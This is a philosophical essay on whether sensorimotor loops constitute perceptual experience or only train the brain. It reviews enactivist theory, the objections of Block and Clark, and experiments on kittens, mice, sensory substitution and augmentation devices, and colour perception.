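# Do sensorimotor loops constitute experience or only train the systems that have it?

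## What a sensorimotor loop is and the three roles it could play

A sensorimotor loop is the cycle in which an animal's movements change what reaches its senses, and what reaches its senses shapes its next movement. Philosophers and cognitive scientists agree that these loops matter for seeing, hearing and touching, but disagree about how they relate to *phenomenal experience*, which is what it is like to see red, hear a voice or have a stomach ache. Enactivists hold that perceiving is an activity of a whole organism in its surroundings, and many conclude that the loop is part of what makes up an experience. Their critics, chiefly the philosophers Ned Block and Andy Clark, answer that the loop may only prepare the brain, and that activity in the prepared brain is then enough for experience.

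### Once round a tomato

In a talk for Big Think, the philosopher Alva Noë gives the example of looking at a tomato on a counter. No light from the back of the tomato reaches his retina, yet he has a visual sense of a bulging, three-dimensional thing with a back. Suppose someone looking at such a tomato starts to walk round it.

Her brain sends commands to the muscles of her legs and to the muscles that keep her eyes on the tomato. The muscles contract, and her body swings a little to the left. A previously hidden strip of the tomato's skin now faces her, and a strip on the other side is out of view. Light from the new strip falls on her retina, and the tomato's outline changes slightly. The signals from her eyes change, which changes the activity in her brain, and that activity leads to the next command, perhaps to take another step or to pause over a bruise that has just come into view.

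A little notation makes the later arguments easier to follow. Let *x* stand for her neural state, *m* for her movement, *w* for the world, including where her body is in it, and *s* for her sensory input. Let *θ* stand for her parameters, the lasting settings of her nervous system such as the strengths of its synapses. One turn of the loop, from a moment *t* to the next, is then:

- m(t) = g(x(t), θ): the neural state produces a movement.
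- w(t+1) = h(w(t), m(t)): the movement changes how body and world stand to each other.
- s(t+1) = r(w(t+1)): the new relation fixes what reaches the senses.
- x(t+1) = f(x(t), s(t+1), θ): the new input, together with the previous neural state, produces the next one.

The parts of a real loop run continuously instead of taking turns, and *w* also changes without her acting. If someone else turned the tomato on a plate while she stood still, her retina would receive much the same series of images as when she walks round it, but her own steps would not have produced them. The parameters *θ* also change, depending on what has passed through the loop before. They usually change slowly enough to be treated as constant for the few seconds of a walk round a tomato, but this simplification does not suit every loop.

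### Enactivism and the laws of the loop

Enactivism got its name and its first full statement from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. *Hurley's Transcendental Enactivism* quotes their two-part definition as the canonical one. The first part is that "perception consists in perceptually guided action", and the second is that cognitive structures emerge from the recurring sensorimotor patterns that make such guidance possible. The second part concerns the origins of cognitive structures and could be true of any brain that learns by moving. The dispute over experience starts from the first part, which is a claim about what perception is.

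Ten years later, O'Regan and Noë (2001) turned the general idea into a theory of seeing in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*. They start by objecting that a pattern of neural firing, however well it correlates with an experience, doesn't explain why that firing goes with seeing rather than hearing, or with any experience at all. They look for the explanation in the rules by which sensory input changes with movement, which they call sensorimotor contingencies.

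Some of these rules come from the sense organ. When the eye turns, the image shifts and distorts across the curved retina, depending on the size of the turn. When the eye closes, the image goes blank, and when the body moves forward, the pattern on the retina expands. The rules for hearing are different. Blinking doesn't affect it, but turning the head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other. Other rules come from the object. Walking round the tomato makes parts of it appear and disappear, whereas a hand can close round nearly all of it at once, and touching it this way involves no point of view. O'Regan and Noë even identify the visual quality of a shape with the set of all the distortions it would undergo if the shape or the viewer moved relative to the other.

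In the notation above, a contingency is how r(h(w, m)) varies with *m*. That expression contains neither *x* nor *θ*, so contingencies are facts about eyes, bodies and objects. O'Regan and Noë use "mastery" of these contingencies to mean a practical know-how that people mostly cannot put into words. Mastery is a fact about the perceiver, and so about *f*, *g* and *θ*.

Their best argument for taking the rules seriously concerns a straight line. If the eye moves along a very long straight line, the line stimulates the same receptors before and after the movement, so *s* stays the same. If the eye moves off the line, *s* changes drastically. If the optic nerve were scrambled in any fixed way, the signal would still stay the same as the eye moved along the line, because the same input would be scrambled in the same way. The brain can therefore detect straightness from this constancy under movement,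 whatever code it uses and without an internal picture of a straight line.

This is a good argument that movement supplies information that a single retinal image lacks, but it does not yet count against a purely neural account of the experience. A brain that has registered the constancy carries the result in *x*, and O'Regan and Noë themselves write that the brain can abstract the laws from the distortions and that the laws are what "codes shape". A critic can accept this and still hold that once the coding is in place, the experience requires nothing else.

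O'Regan and Noë's theory goes beyond this modest reading because it requires the perceiver to exercise the mastery now. A person stores know-how for countless objects, but on their account she sees a tomato only when she is using the know-how that fits tomatoes. They compare this to a missile guidance system, which may hold programs for many kinds of aircraft but follows the one that suits its current target. The missile also shows that exercise is not enough for awareness. A driver deep in conversation responds to the traffic without noticing the colour of the car ahead, and they say she becomes visually aware of the colour only when she also uses it in thinking, planning or talking. They believe that the two kinds of contingency, together with this further use, leave little to explain about what it is like to see. Their text leaves open whether "exercise" requires actual movement or only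 a readiness to move.

### Vehicles, contents and means

The tomato's hidden back is part of what the person's experience is about, but it need not be part of the physical process by which she has the experience. Philosophers call what a mental state presents or is about its *content* and the physical process that realises the state its *vehicle*. Clark (2009), in *Spreading the Joy?*, gives the example of a thought that the beach is distant. The beach is far away, but the neural activity that realises the thought is in the thinker's head. Similarly, a toothache feels as if it is in the tooth, but its vehicle may be elsewhere.

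The dispute is about the vehicle of experience. A claim that experience extends to the far side of things, or that its character matches the rules of exploration, is only about content. An enactivist needs a further argument to establish the *extended conscious mind*, the thesis that the vehicles of some experiences include processes outside the nervous system.

Susan Hurley, whose work shaped the enactivist side of the argument, distinguished two ways in which perception might depend on action. The dependence is *instrumental* if action is only a means to new input, and perception depends directly on the input alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action-based Theories of Perception* (2015) gives the example of a person who sniffs and walks about to find the source of a bad smell. The Input-Output Picture is Hurley's name for the view that all dependence is of this kind. The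 dependence is *non-instrumental*, or constitutive, if the action is part of the perceiving itself. *Sensorimotor Expectations and the Visual Field* calls the causal claim uninterestingly true, since what you see changes when you move your head. Clark adds that when a turn of the head brings a new view, the neural activity caused by the turn may be the entire vehicle of that view.

*Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism* (Hurley, 1998) also distinguishes what explains a particular thought on a particular occasion from what explains why a creature can have thoughts of that type at all. Upbringing and evolution explain the capacity. They may lie outside the head, but explaining the capacity doesn't make them part of a thought's vehicle. Hurley proposes identifying the vehicle by taking the full explanation of the particular thought and subtracting whatever explains only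 the capacity. She leaves open whether the remainder could extend into the world. But if relations between distant events inside one brain can serve as a vehicle, she sees no reason in principle why relations between brain and world could not.

Her subtraction usefully removes history, but taken literally it leaves too much, because a present process can be a mere cause of experience just as a past one can. The light coming off the tomato and the step that brought the bruise into view both help explain why the person has this experience now, and both remain after the subtraction. Yet Clark would call them causes of the experience and not part of its vehicle.

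### Training, driving and constituting

The choice between training the brain and constituting the experience is therefore too coarse. A loop could play three roles. Let *E* be an experience lasting a second or two, and let capital letters stand for the whole course of each variable over that time: *X* for the neural activity, *M* for the movements, *W* for the changing world and *S* for the input.

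In the **training role**, earlier turns of the loop set *θ*. Given those settings, *X* is enough for *E*, and *E* can occur whether or not the loop is running.

In the **driving role**, the loop is running now. Incoming *S* shapes the course of *X*, and *M* shapes the order in which *S* arrives. But *E* consists in *X* alone, so anything else that produced the same *X* in a brain with the same *θ* would produce the same experience.

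In the **constituting role**, the loop is running now, and *E* consists at least partly in the whole process in which *X*, *M*, *W* and *S* affect one another. The neural activity *X* is one part of the vehicle, and the same *X* in a brain without the rest of the loop would realise a different experience or none.

Of the three roles, only constituting is incompatible with *neural sufficiency*, the claim that the right brain activity is enough for an experience whatever the body and the world are doing. A loop that trained the brain last year may also drive it or help to constitute an experience today. Driving and constituting, as defined here, exclude each other for any one experience, but a constituting loop does everything a driving loop does, including bringing about *X* from moment to moment. We should therefore expect evidence that the loop now influences the brain in either case.

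Two comparisons in Noë's *Précis of Action in Perception* (2006) show how easy it is to overlook the driving role. Noë denies that moving relates to seeing as carrying a camera relates to the photograph, or as a boxer's training relates to his left hook, and he classes both relations simply as not constitutive. The boxer's training fits the training role exactly, because it is in the past and the punch is just as good however he learned it. The camera is closer to the driving role, because where the photographer has carried it determines what it photographs. A film camera carried through a room while it records would be closer still, since the carrying continues throughout the shot and determines every frame but is not part of the film. *Sensorimotor theory and enactivism* (Degenaar and O'Regan, 2015) gives another example like the boxer's training, a scaffold that is needed to build a certain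 stone bridge but is not part of the bridge.

Much of the literature conflates the two non-constitutive roles, training the system and causing its experience in the present. Clark objects that enactivists mistake evidence of "training and tuning", which is a past role, for evidence of a continuing one. Block's objection, that a cause of experience need not be part of it, applies to present causes as well. In *Sensorimotor knowledge and the radical alternative*, Loughlin separates a learning objection from a causal-constitutive objection and argues that sensorimotor theory can answer the first and still fall to the second. This happens when someone shows that the loop drives experience and infers that it constitutes experience. A critic can make the opposite mistake by showing that the loop is only a cause and concluding that it stopped playing a role once learning ended.

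### Four cases

The three roles lead to different predictions about a dreaming person, a patient who cannot move, a viewer who receives a recording of someone's sensory input, and a system that can no longer learn. The table gives the predictions for each role, assuming the loop plays no other role apart from the training that every case presupposes.

| Case | Training role | Driving role | Constituting role |
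|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer: almost no input answers to movement | Experience can be as rich as in waking life | Experience thins out or changes wherever *X* needs live input | No experience of the waking kind; a dream has a different vehicle |
| Paralysed patient: commands produce no movement, but light and sound still arrive | No change | No change as long as the remaining input keeps *X* on course | Loss or change, to the extent that movement is gone |
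| Viewer of a replay: *S* is as before, but does not depend on the viewer's *M* | No change | No change if *X* is as before; a change if *X* registers the mismatch between movement and input | A change, even if *X* is as before |
| System with frozen parameters: the loop runs, but *θ* stays fixed | No change, if the training came first | No change | No change, unless learning is itself part of the experience |

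Real cases don't fit neatly into the rows. Noë points out that most paralysed people can still move their eyes and head, so they still have loops, though smaller ones, and that they keep their practical grasp of what movement would do. If people can exercise this mastery without moving, sensorimotor theory predicts no loss of experience in paralysis, which makes it hard to distinguish from an account on which experience depends on stored settings. Loughlin retells a harder case from the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, in which a 74-year-old woman had surgery under anaesthetic and a muscle-blocking drug, and later recalled the pain of the incision and her surgeon's words. Dreams are easier for the enactivist to accommodate. O'Regan and Noë mention that blinking has no effect in a dream, which they count as one way dreaming departs from the laws of normal seeing. Hurley had warned, when discussing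 thoughts about absent things, that the same content need not have the same vehicle. An enactivist can say this about a dreamed tomato and a seen one, but then needs an independent reason to believe that the vehicles differ.

The row for frozen parameters tests only the assumption that learning and experiencing are separable, because all three roles allow a fully trained system to have experience while *θ* is fixed.

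Suppose an experimenter cuts the loop. If the experience continues unchanged, the loop was not needed at that moment, as we would expect if it only trains the system, although some other source of activity may have replaced it. If the experience stops at once, the loop must do more than train, because *θ* is the same as it was a second earlier. But the loop could have been either driving *X* or constituting part of the experience. Noë cites experiments from the 1950s and 1960s in which an image faded from view when it moved with the eye and so stayed at one place on the retina. He takes them to suggest that perceptual sensation needs some minimal movement of eye and body, and he also thinks the fading is probably a form of sensory fatigue, as when people stop feeling a ring on the finger. If it is fatigue, the receptors tire, the input no longer sustains *X*, and the experience ends because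 *X* has ended, which is the driving role. The image would also fade if the loop were part of the experience. To tell the two roles apart, the experimenter would have to cut the loop while keeping *X* on the course it would otherwise have taken, and she can't control *X* just by cutting the loop.

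## Experiments in which acting changes how things are perceived

The experiments that enactivists cite most often test whether two animals that receive the same visual stimulation come to perceive differently when only one of them produces it by moving. This is a simpler question than whether the sensorimotor loop is part of an experience. Researchers have often found that the animals do come to perceive differently, but they disagree about why.

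### Kittens, prisms and self-produced movement

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment on ten pairs of kittens. They kept eight pairs in darkness until one kitten in each pair was strong enough to pull the other, at eight to twelve weeks old. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten walked in a harness attached to a pivoted beam. The other rode at the far end in a box, which turned whenever the walker turned, so both kittens saw the stripes move in much the same way. After 9 to 63 hours of this, the walkers had begun to stretch out their paws when lowered towards a surface.

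Held and Hein then put the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass with a patterned surface just beneath it on one side and far below it on the other. The walkers stepped onto the shallow side in all twelve trials, while the riders stepped onto the two sides about equally often. All the kittens could move freely during this test and differed only in what they had done before. The result is therefore evidence about learning, and leaves open what a trained animal needs in order to see.

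It is also unclear how impaired the riders' vision was. Their eyes followed moving objects, and after 48 hours of freedom in a lit room they too passed the tests. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, repeat a suggestion by the philosopher Jesse Prinz that the riders may have had the same visual experiences as the walkers and lacked only a mapping from what they saw to commands for their legs.

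*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes several follow-up experiments by Held's team that narrow the possible explanations. In one, each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while it rode. It later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second, so riding had not simply made it reluctant to move. Other kittens, raised unable to see their own paws, stretched them towards an approaching surface but could not aim them. Kittens that had seen their paws with only one eye could aim only with that eye. An eye that can trigger the stretch is already supplying some information about the surface. These kittens lacked a link from that eye to one particular movement, which fits Prinz's suggestion better than the idea that they could not see depth.

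The carousel result proved hard to replicate. In 1988 Walk, Shepherd and Miller asked whether the riders had paid less attention to their surroundings. They let some kittens watch toy cars racing round a track, and let others drive their own cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could tell the deep side from the shallow one without having walked, while kittens with similar exposure to light but less to attend to could not. This is good evidence that learning about depth does not require walking. But Froese and Ortiz-Garin point out that the kittens in every condition could still move their heads and eyes, so the experiment does not show that such learning can happen without any sensorimotor loop.

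Held also tested adult humans. Participants looked through a prism that shifted the apparent position of their hand, and marked where they saw the corners of a square. They learned to correct for the shift if they moved the hand themselves, but not if an experimenter moved it for them or if it stayed still. Walking in prisms had a similar effect on judgements of direction, but riding in a wheelchair did not, even when participants drove it themselves. Held's team concluded that the feedback has to come from the same kind of movement that is being relearned. Bermejo and colleagues expect that people would also adapt in the wheelchair if they had more time, and that experienced wheelchair users would adapt faster.

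Held's studies of tilted and curved lines are more relevant to experience than studies of aiming, because they tested how things look. Participants wore goggles that make lines look tilted or curved, and explored a scene of scattered spots with no lines in it. When they took the goggles off, they misjudged lines in the opposite direction. The error was about as large as the original distortion if they had walked, and much smaller if someone had wheeled them along the same route. The studies show that what people learn by moving can affect how lines look to them later, but not that a person has to be moving to see a line as bent.

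Other laboratories obtained mixed results. Several found no difference between active and passive movement, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. By the 1970s most researchers had concluded that self-produced movement helps adaptation but isn't essential to it. Bermejo and colleagues think the results conflict partly because the word "passive" doesn't distinguish between who starts a movement, who controls it and who monitors it. They argue that self-generated activity is a constitutive part of perceptual *learning*. This may be right, but it wouldn't show that the activity is also part of the experiences the learner has later.

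### Mice whose running moved the walls

In *Visuomotor coupling shapes the functional development of mouse visual cortex* (2017), Attinger, Wang and Keller describe their modern version of the carousel. They reared mice in darkness from birth and, starting on day 32, gave them six two-hour sessions of light over twelve days. During a session, each mouse ran on a ball with its head fixed, surrounded by a screen that showed the walls of a virtual corridor. The mice trained in pairs. The coupled mouse's running moved the walls on both screens, so both mice saw the same visual flow. The uncoupled mouse could run freely, but its running had no effect on what it saw.

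The researchers then recorded neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, in nine mice from each group. This time every mouse controlled its own corridor. At random moments while the mouse was running, the walls stopped for one second, creating a mismatch between its movement and what it saw. Afterwards the researchers replayed the same visual sequence and examined the halts that occurred while the mouse was standing still.

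In the coupled mice, 38 per cent of 2,259 excitatory neurons responded to a mismatch, compared with 20 per cent of 2,104 in the uncoupled mice. On average, neurons in the coupled mice hardly responded when the walls stopped during the replay while the animal was standing still. In the uncoupled mice, the average response to the walls stopping was about the same size whether the mouse was running or standing still.

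Both signals reached the cortex in both groups, since the neurons responded normally when the mouse began to run and when the walls began to move. The groups differed in how the signals combined. Attinger and colleagues propose that a mismatch neuron subtracts visual flow from running. Running excites the neuron, visual flow inhibits it, and the two roughly cancel when the walls move in step with the running. If the walls stop while the mouse is running, the inhibition falls away and the neuron fires. Consistent with this, neurons excited by running tended to be inhibited by visual flow in coupled mice, whereas in uncoupled mice they tended to be excited by flow as well. The researchers also tested the circuit in normally reared mice by switching on a class of inhibitory cells that respond strongly to visual flow, and this suppressed the mismatch response.

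In this study, the loop had a training role, because its earlier turns helped to set the parameters *θ*. But a mismatch response also depends on how the mouse's running and its visual input are related at that moment. The same halt leads to different neural activity in a running mouse and a resting one, as we should expect if the loop also has a driving role. This difference in neural activity doesn't establish that the mouse's experience differs. The pupils of coupled mice did widen more, roughly half a second after the neural response, and the researchers suggest that this may reflect a startle.

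The neural differences caused by uncoupled rearing disappeared over eight days of more normal experience. In a separate cohort, uncoupled mice learned to navigate a virtual environment and to report mismatches within a few one-hour sessions.

Uncoupling also removes both the mouse's control over the walls and the regular relation between its running and their movement. Froese and Ortiz-Garin argue that either change could explain the result. Separating them would require an animal whose movements and sensations went together in the normal way while something else produced the movements. The kitten carousel did not achieve this either, because the riding kittens' legs were not making walking movements.

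Later work has added detail to the mouse result. *NMDA receptors in visual cortex are necessary for normal visuomotor integration* links how the cortex combines running and vision to a type of receptor that many synapses need to change their strength, as we would expect if the coupling works by altering *θ*. *Multimodal mismatch responses in mouse auditory cortex* reports that stopping the walls produced no measurable overall response in the auditory cortex, so the mismatch response is not a general signal throughout the brain.

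### Seeing with the skin

Experiments on animals reveal little about what an experience is like, which is one reason philosophers have paid so much attention to *sensory substitution*, in which a device delivers information normally gathered by one sense through another. Paul Bach-y-Rita and his colleagues described the best-known device in *Vision Substitution by Tactile Image Projection* (1969). A blind person sat in a dentist's chair with 400 small vibrating points in the backrest, arranged in a 20-by-20 grid. A television camera stood beside the chair. The points vibrated where the camera's image was bright, so the user felt a coarse picture of the scene on their back.

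Users began by telling vertical lines from horizontal and curved ones, and went on to recognise familiar objects. When the camera stood still or someone else moved it, they described sensations on their backs. Once they had practised steering it themselves, they began to report objects in front of them. *Impact of a Vibrotactile Belt on Emotionally Challenging Everyday Situations* also links the early users' success in recognising and locating objects to active handling of the device. Froese and Ortiz-Garin note that later studies consistently find better performance when the sensations depend on the user's own movements.

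Steering the camera could teach the user how the sensations change with movement, or she may have to keep steering in order to perceive an object at a distance. An incident Bach-y-Rita recounted favours the first possibility. An experimenter zoomed the camera without telling the trained user, and the image on his back suddenly grew. He threw up his arms and leaned backwards, as if something were coming at him from the front, although the vibrations were behind him and he had not caused the change. Bach-y-Rita also reported that trained users could move the vibrating grid to another part of the body, or the camera from hand to head, without having to learn everything again, so what they had learned was evidently not tied to one patch of skin. A single anecdote is weak evidence, and the man had steered the camera a good deal before the zoom surprised him. But the incident suggests that a trained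 user can sometimes perceive something at a distance through input that she isn't producing at that moment.

Researchers also dispute how closely such experiences resemble vision. The most sceptical view comes from a review by Ophelia Deroy and Malika Auvray, which Schumann and O'Regan (2017) discuss in *Sensory augmentation*. Users can locate and identify things, but usually only from a small set of known items, and more slowly and less accurately than by sight. Even after months or years of use, many describe working out the answer by explicit strategies. Deroy and Auvray conclude that these skills are "acquired cognitive extensions to existing perceptual skills". They compare using such a device to reading, where people take in information through the eyes or fingertips without acquiring a new sense. Kiverstein and Farina take a middle position in *Do Sensory Substitution Devices Extend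 the Conscious Mind?*, holding that users still have tactile sensations but that a skilled user's perceptual experiences are not merely tactile.

A person can perceive an object as out in front of her without the experience being visual, as when she hears a sound from across a room. The reports from steering users are fairly good evidence that they perceive objects as being at a distance, but much weaker evidence that the experience is like seeing.

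Brain studies of trained users make a purely visual interpretation harder to defend. Ptito and Kupers (2005) used a smaller device that sends the camera's image to the tongue as a pattern of electrical pulses. They trained sighted controls and people who had been blind from early in life to tell which way a letter T was pointing. After training, brain scans showed activity across large parts of the visual cortex in the blind users but none there in the controls.

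Kupers and colleagues (2006) then stimulated the visual cortex with magnetic pulses through the skull. Before training, no participant felt anything on the tongue. After training, some blind participants but no sighted controls felt touches on the tongue, in places that varied with the spot stimulated. Kupers and colleagues concluded that activity in these participants' visual cortex gives rise to tactile experience.

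This finding is unusually direct evidence about perception after learning. During the pulse there was no camera image and no pattern on the tongue, and the participant was not exploring anything. The participant still felt a brief tactile sensation, which the training had made possible. Hurley and Noë called such cases *neural deference*, in which a cortical area that receives unusual input comes to support experience that fits its new source instead of its old one. They explain deference by the area's role in how the person interacts with the world. The magnetic pulses do not refute this account of how the change comes about, but they show that at least one simple experience can occur afterwards without the activity that produced the change. Feeling a touch on the tongue is far simpler than perceiving an object across a room, though, and the experiment leaves open whether stimulation alone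 could produce the more complex experience.

### A compass round the waist and a waterfall in the north

Sensory substitution replaces a missing sense, whereas *sensory augmentation* supplies information that humans normally can't sense. Nagel and colleagues (2005), at the University of Osnabrück, did this with a belt containing a compass and a ring of small vibrating motors. Only the motor nearest north vibrates. When someone facing north turns right to face east, the vibration moves from her navel to her left hip. This is a new sensorimotor contingency, because every turn of the body produces a particular change on the skin.

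According to *Design of embodied interfaces for engaging spatial cognition*, people who wore the belt for several weeks stopped noticing the vibration but drew on it for their sense of direction. In another study, blind people who had worn the belt for a long time were better at pointing back to the start of a winding path when they had it on. In *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation*, the belt pointed to the north of a virtual reality world.

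*Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (König, Schumann and colleagues, 2016) is the most thorough test of how wearing the belt affects experience. Nine participants wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks and navigated outdoors for about an hour and a half a day. Five controls did the same amount of navigation without a belt. Eight of the nine wearers and none of the controls reported a new sense of space. One wearer said in the sixth week that space was "getting wider and deeper". The wearers' ratings of how well they grasped spatial relations rose by about 0.11 points per week on a five-point scale, while the controls' ratings stayed flat.

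Other measures gave less support. Neither the belt nor the training had a significant effect on a homing task, in which participants walked a curved path while remembering numbers and then had to return to the start. During the first night of training, the wearers spent more time in the sleep stage associated with learning new skills, as the researchers had predicted. The researchers had also predicted more power in one band of brain waves during sleep, but they found less and interpreted the decrease as a sign of sensorimotor processing. I would give little weight to this measure, because they counted it in favour of their hypothesis even though the result was the opposite of what they had predicted.

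The brain scans have a similar weakness. Between the first scan and the last, activity fell in areas that plan movement, and a tactile area stopped responding differently when the belt was on and when it was off. But König and colleagues found no significant interaction between group and date in the regions they examined, so the scans don't establish that the changes came from wearing the belt rather than from seven weeks of navigation or familiarity with the scanner.

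The remaining evidence is the wearers' reports, which are detailed and differ clearly from those of the controls. But the controls wore no belt of any kind, so the comparison can't rule out the effect of wearing an interesting device and expecting it to do something. If we take the reports at face value, they are mostly evidence about learning. The wearers were still moving with the belt's signal while their sense of space changed, so the study can't separate the effects of the skill they had built up from the effects of using the signal at the time.

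Schumann and O'Regan designed their auditory compass to overcome some of these problems. The device plays the sound of a waterfall through headphones and adjusts it as the head turns, so that it always seems to come from the north and the listener can locate it much as she would a real waterfall. In their experiments, blindfolded participants were turned on a motorised chair while the sound moved half or twice as far as it should have. A turn of 180 degrees could therefore sound like one of 90 or 360 degrees.

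Afterwards the researchers turned the sound off, played white noise, rotated the chair and asked the participants to show with a pointer how far they had turned. Those who had trained with the halved signal judged turns to be smaller than before, and those who had trained with the doubled signal judged them to be larger. The second experiment varied the speeds so that participants could not judge the angle by counting seconds. Its fifteen participants trained for 25 minutes on each of two days, usually within the same week and at most three weeks apart. At the start of the second day, their judgements were still distorted. According to the fitted lines, an extra 90 degrees of real rotation now felt like about 60 degrees to people who had trained with the halved signal, and about 113 to those who had trained with the doubled one.

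The sound was off, so participants couldn't have used it to correct their answers. Schumann and O'Regan conclude that the training had changed the perception of rotation itself. I think this is the most plausible reading, although a pointer records a judgement and not the feeling behind it. The result is also the clearest evidence from augmentation that an effect on perception outlasts the loop that produced it. It is weaker evidence that acting matters, because participants steered the chair in some blocks and a computer steered it in alternate ones, and the experiment did not compare the two. A person might recalibrate just as well by being turned passively while listening.

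### Colour

Colour seems an unpromising case for sensorimotor theory because a red patch looks just as red to someone who keeps still. Bompas and O'Regan (2006) tried to create a new link between eye movements and colour. Participants looked back and forth between a red patch on the left and a green patch on the right, which appeared one after the other, so every eye movement to the right went with a change from red to green. After 40 minutes, they saw yellow patches in the same two places. Identical yellows no longer matched, and the left patch had to be slightly redder than the right for the two to look the same.

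Forty minutes of practice changed the participants' settings, and the colour they saw afterwards depended on which way their eyes had moved or were now pointing. A movement can therefore affect the colour a person sees at the time, in addition to any effect of earlier learning.

Philipona and O'Regan (2006) used calculation to try to explain why people treat some hues as special. A *unique hue* is one that seems pure, such as a yellow with no trace of red or green. They looked for the explanation in the way surfaces change incoming light, whereas theorists usually look to the wiring of the visual system or to culture.

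Suppose someone carries a coloured object from sunlight into shade and then under a lamp. For each kind of light, let *u* be the three numbers that say how strongly the light itself would excite the three types of cone in the human eye, and let *v* be the corresponding numbers for the light that the surface reflects. Philipona and O'Regan found that, to a good approximation,

v = A u,

where *A* is a three-by-three table of numbers that belongs to the surface and stays the same when the light changes. For most surfaces, *u* can vary in three independent ways and so can *v*. For a few, *A* nearly cancels one or two of these, so that the reflected signal varies almost entirely within a plane or along a line. The law for such a surface is simpler than for others. When Philipona and O'Regan calculated *A* for a standard set of coloured chips, the simplest laws belonged to the chips that people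 across many cultures tend to pick out as red, yellow, green and blue. The same calculation gave reasonable predictions of which lights people call pure.

Silverman (2017), in *Sensorimotor Theory and the Problems of Consciousness*, treats this correspondence as support for identifying colour qualities with sensorimotor laws. The result is striking because the calculation uses nothing about the brain beyond the cones. But the support is indirect. Nobody in this study moved or learned anything, so it doesn't test learning or its effects on perception. It describes regularities that a perceiver could learn. A brain that had adapted to them, over a lifetime or through evolution, might treat the same four colours as special even when the perceiver isn't moving.

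Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015) later found that the correspondence holds for many kinds of light, and even for sensors quite unlike human cones. It depends mainly on how surfaces reflect light. This makes the result more robust, but it also means the result depends less on the perceiver's body than the word "sensorimotor" suggests. Silverman also discusses the psychologist Stephen Palmer's objection that all colours might look uniformly darker than they do while the similarities and differences between them stayed the same. If so, a match between the laws and the pattern of similarities could explain how colours differ from one another, but not why each one looks the way it does. Silverman replies that experiencing a colour just is experiencing one's ability to discriminate it from others, a claim that goes well beyond the calculation.

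### Changing the loop before the test

Apart from the colour calculation, most of these studies change the loop during learning and examine perception afterwards. This is a good way to test whether different learning histories produce different parameters. But the studies don't compare two perceivers with the *same* parameters when only one is moving, so they can't show whether the two would have different experiences. Critics such as Clark infer from these results that loops only train the brain, which is a stronger conclusion than the design supports.

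Some of the evidence concerns how action affects perception as it happens. The mouse's neurons responded differently to the same halt depending on whether the mouse was running, and adapted viewers saw different colours after different eye movements. Bermejo and colleagues cite work in which the same ambiguous visual flow looked different to people who moved their own heads than to people whom an experimenter moved. Froese and Ortiz-Garin, however, found no advantage for the active partner when 35 pairs of people judged widths through a shared touch device. The positive results are consistent with sensorimotor loops either driving experience or constituting it.

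## The objection that loops only train the brain

Noë concluded from sensory substitution that movement does more than help people learn to use a device. In *Action in Perception* (2004), he claimed that experience depends causally on the brain but is "realized in the active life of the skillful animal". Clark, who quotes the passage, reads it as a rejection of the view that brain activity is sufficient for experience. Kiverstein and Farina report that Noë compares the brain to an engine, which can't take anyone anywhere unless it is in a car. He allows that a brain without a normal body and surroundings might support some experience, but doubts that it could support people's usual rich and stable experience of a world.

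### Block's objection and Clark's version of it

In his 2005 review of Noë's book, Ned Block objected that Noë confuses what causes an experience with what constitutes it. If a person would not have had a certain experience without moving, then her movement helped cause the experience, but it need not be part of it. In a passage that Loughlin quotes, Block grants that "the causal sources of our experience include sensorimotor causal loops" but adds that this doesn't settle whether the loops constitute experience.

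Clark gives the example of a television. The incoming signal controls the picture from moment to moment, but this doesn't make the transmitter part of the machinery that is sufficient for the picture. He also quotes a later paper in which Noë calls perceptual consciousness "driven and so partially constituted by the environment". Block rejects this inference from "driven" to "partially constituted".

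Block's objection shows that an inference fails, but not that movement is only a cause. Dell'Anna and Paternoster (2013), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Sensorimotor Approach*, offer a reason for excluding the outside world from the vehicle of experience. If an object changes without changing what reaches the senses, they argue, the perceiver's state stays the same, so the sensory input "screens off" the object. But enactivists can accept that the world affects perception only through the senses. The same reasoning would also make the retina a mere cause, since a change there that never reaches the cortex makes no difference either. It therefore doesn't establish where in the causal chain the vehicle begins.

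Clark makes the objection sharper by describing a specific alternative to Noë's hypothesis. His argument runs as follows:

1. People who learn to control a new sensorimotor loop come to have a new kind of experience, and people who don't control it do not.
2. We should expect this if running the loop is part of the new experience.
3. We should also expect it if running the loop sets parameters in the brain, and neural activity under those parameters is then enough for the experience.
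4. Observations that two hypotheses predict equally well do not favour either of them.
5. So these observations give no reason to reject neural sufficiency.

The argument is valid, but Clark concludes only that the evidence from sensory substitution leaves open the possibility that parameters, "once set, suffice". To show that loops only train the brain, a critic would also need cases in which the same experience occurs without the loop. Clark has a separate argument, about timing, for keeping the vehicle of experience in the head.

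### A trained user of the tactile device

Suppose a blind woman tries Bach-y-Rita's device for the first time. She pans the camera across a room, vibrations sweep across her back, and she feels them there. After some practice, she pans the camera the same way and gets the same vibrations, but now she reports a chair in front of her.

Her sensory input *s* is the same on both occasions, but her parameters *θ* have changed, so it now leads to a different course of neural activity *X*. Clark suggests that this difference could be enough for the new experience. But her steering has changed too, because *θ* also affects how she moves. She used to swing the camera about and now turns it to find the edge of the chair. We therefore can't tell by comparing her before and after training whether the new experience depends on her altered settings alone or also on the skilled way her loop now runs.

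The evidence that passive users fail to perceive objects at a distance, which enactivists often cite, has the same weakness. Hurley and Noë, in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003), say that their theory predicts this failure because a user has to move to *acquire* practical knowledge of how the vibrations change. Clark could fully accept this explanation, because it is about learning.

A different experiment could show that the view that loops only train the brain is false. The trained woman would steer the camera while someone rolled a ball towards it, and the experimenters would record the vibrations. They would then take away the controls and play the recording back on her skin. If only her settings matter, she should again perceive a ball coming towards her. If she feels only a buzz spreading across her back, and can perceive approaching objects again as soon as she gets the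 controls back, the loop must have been doing more than training her.

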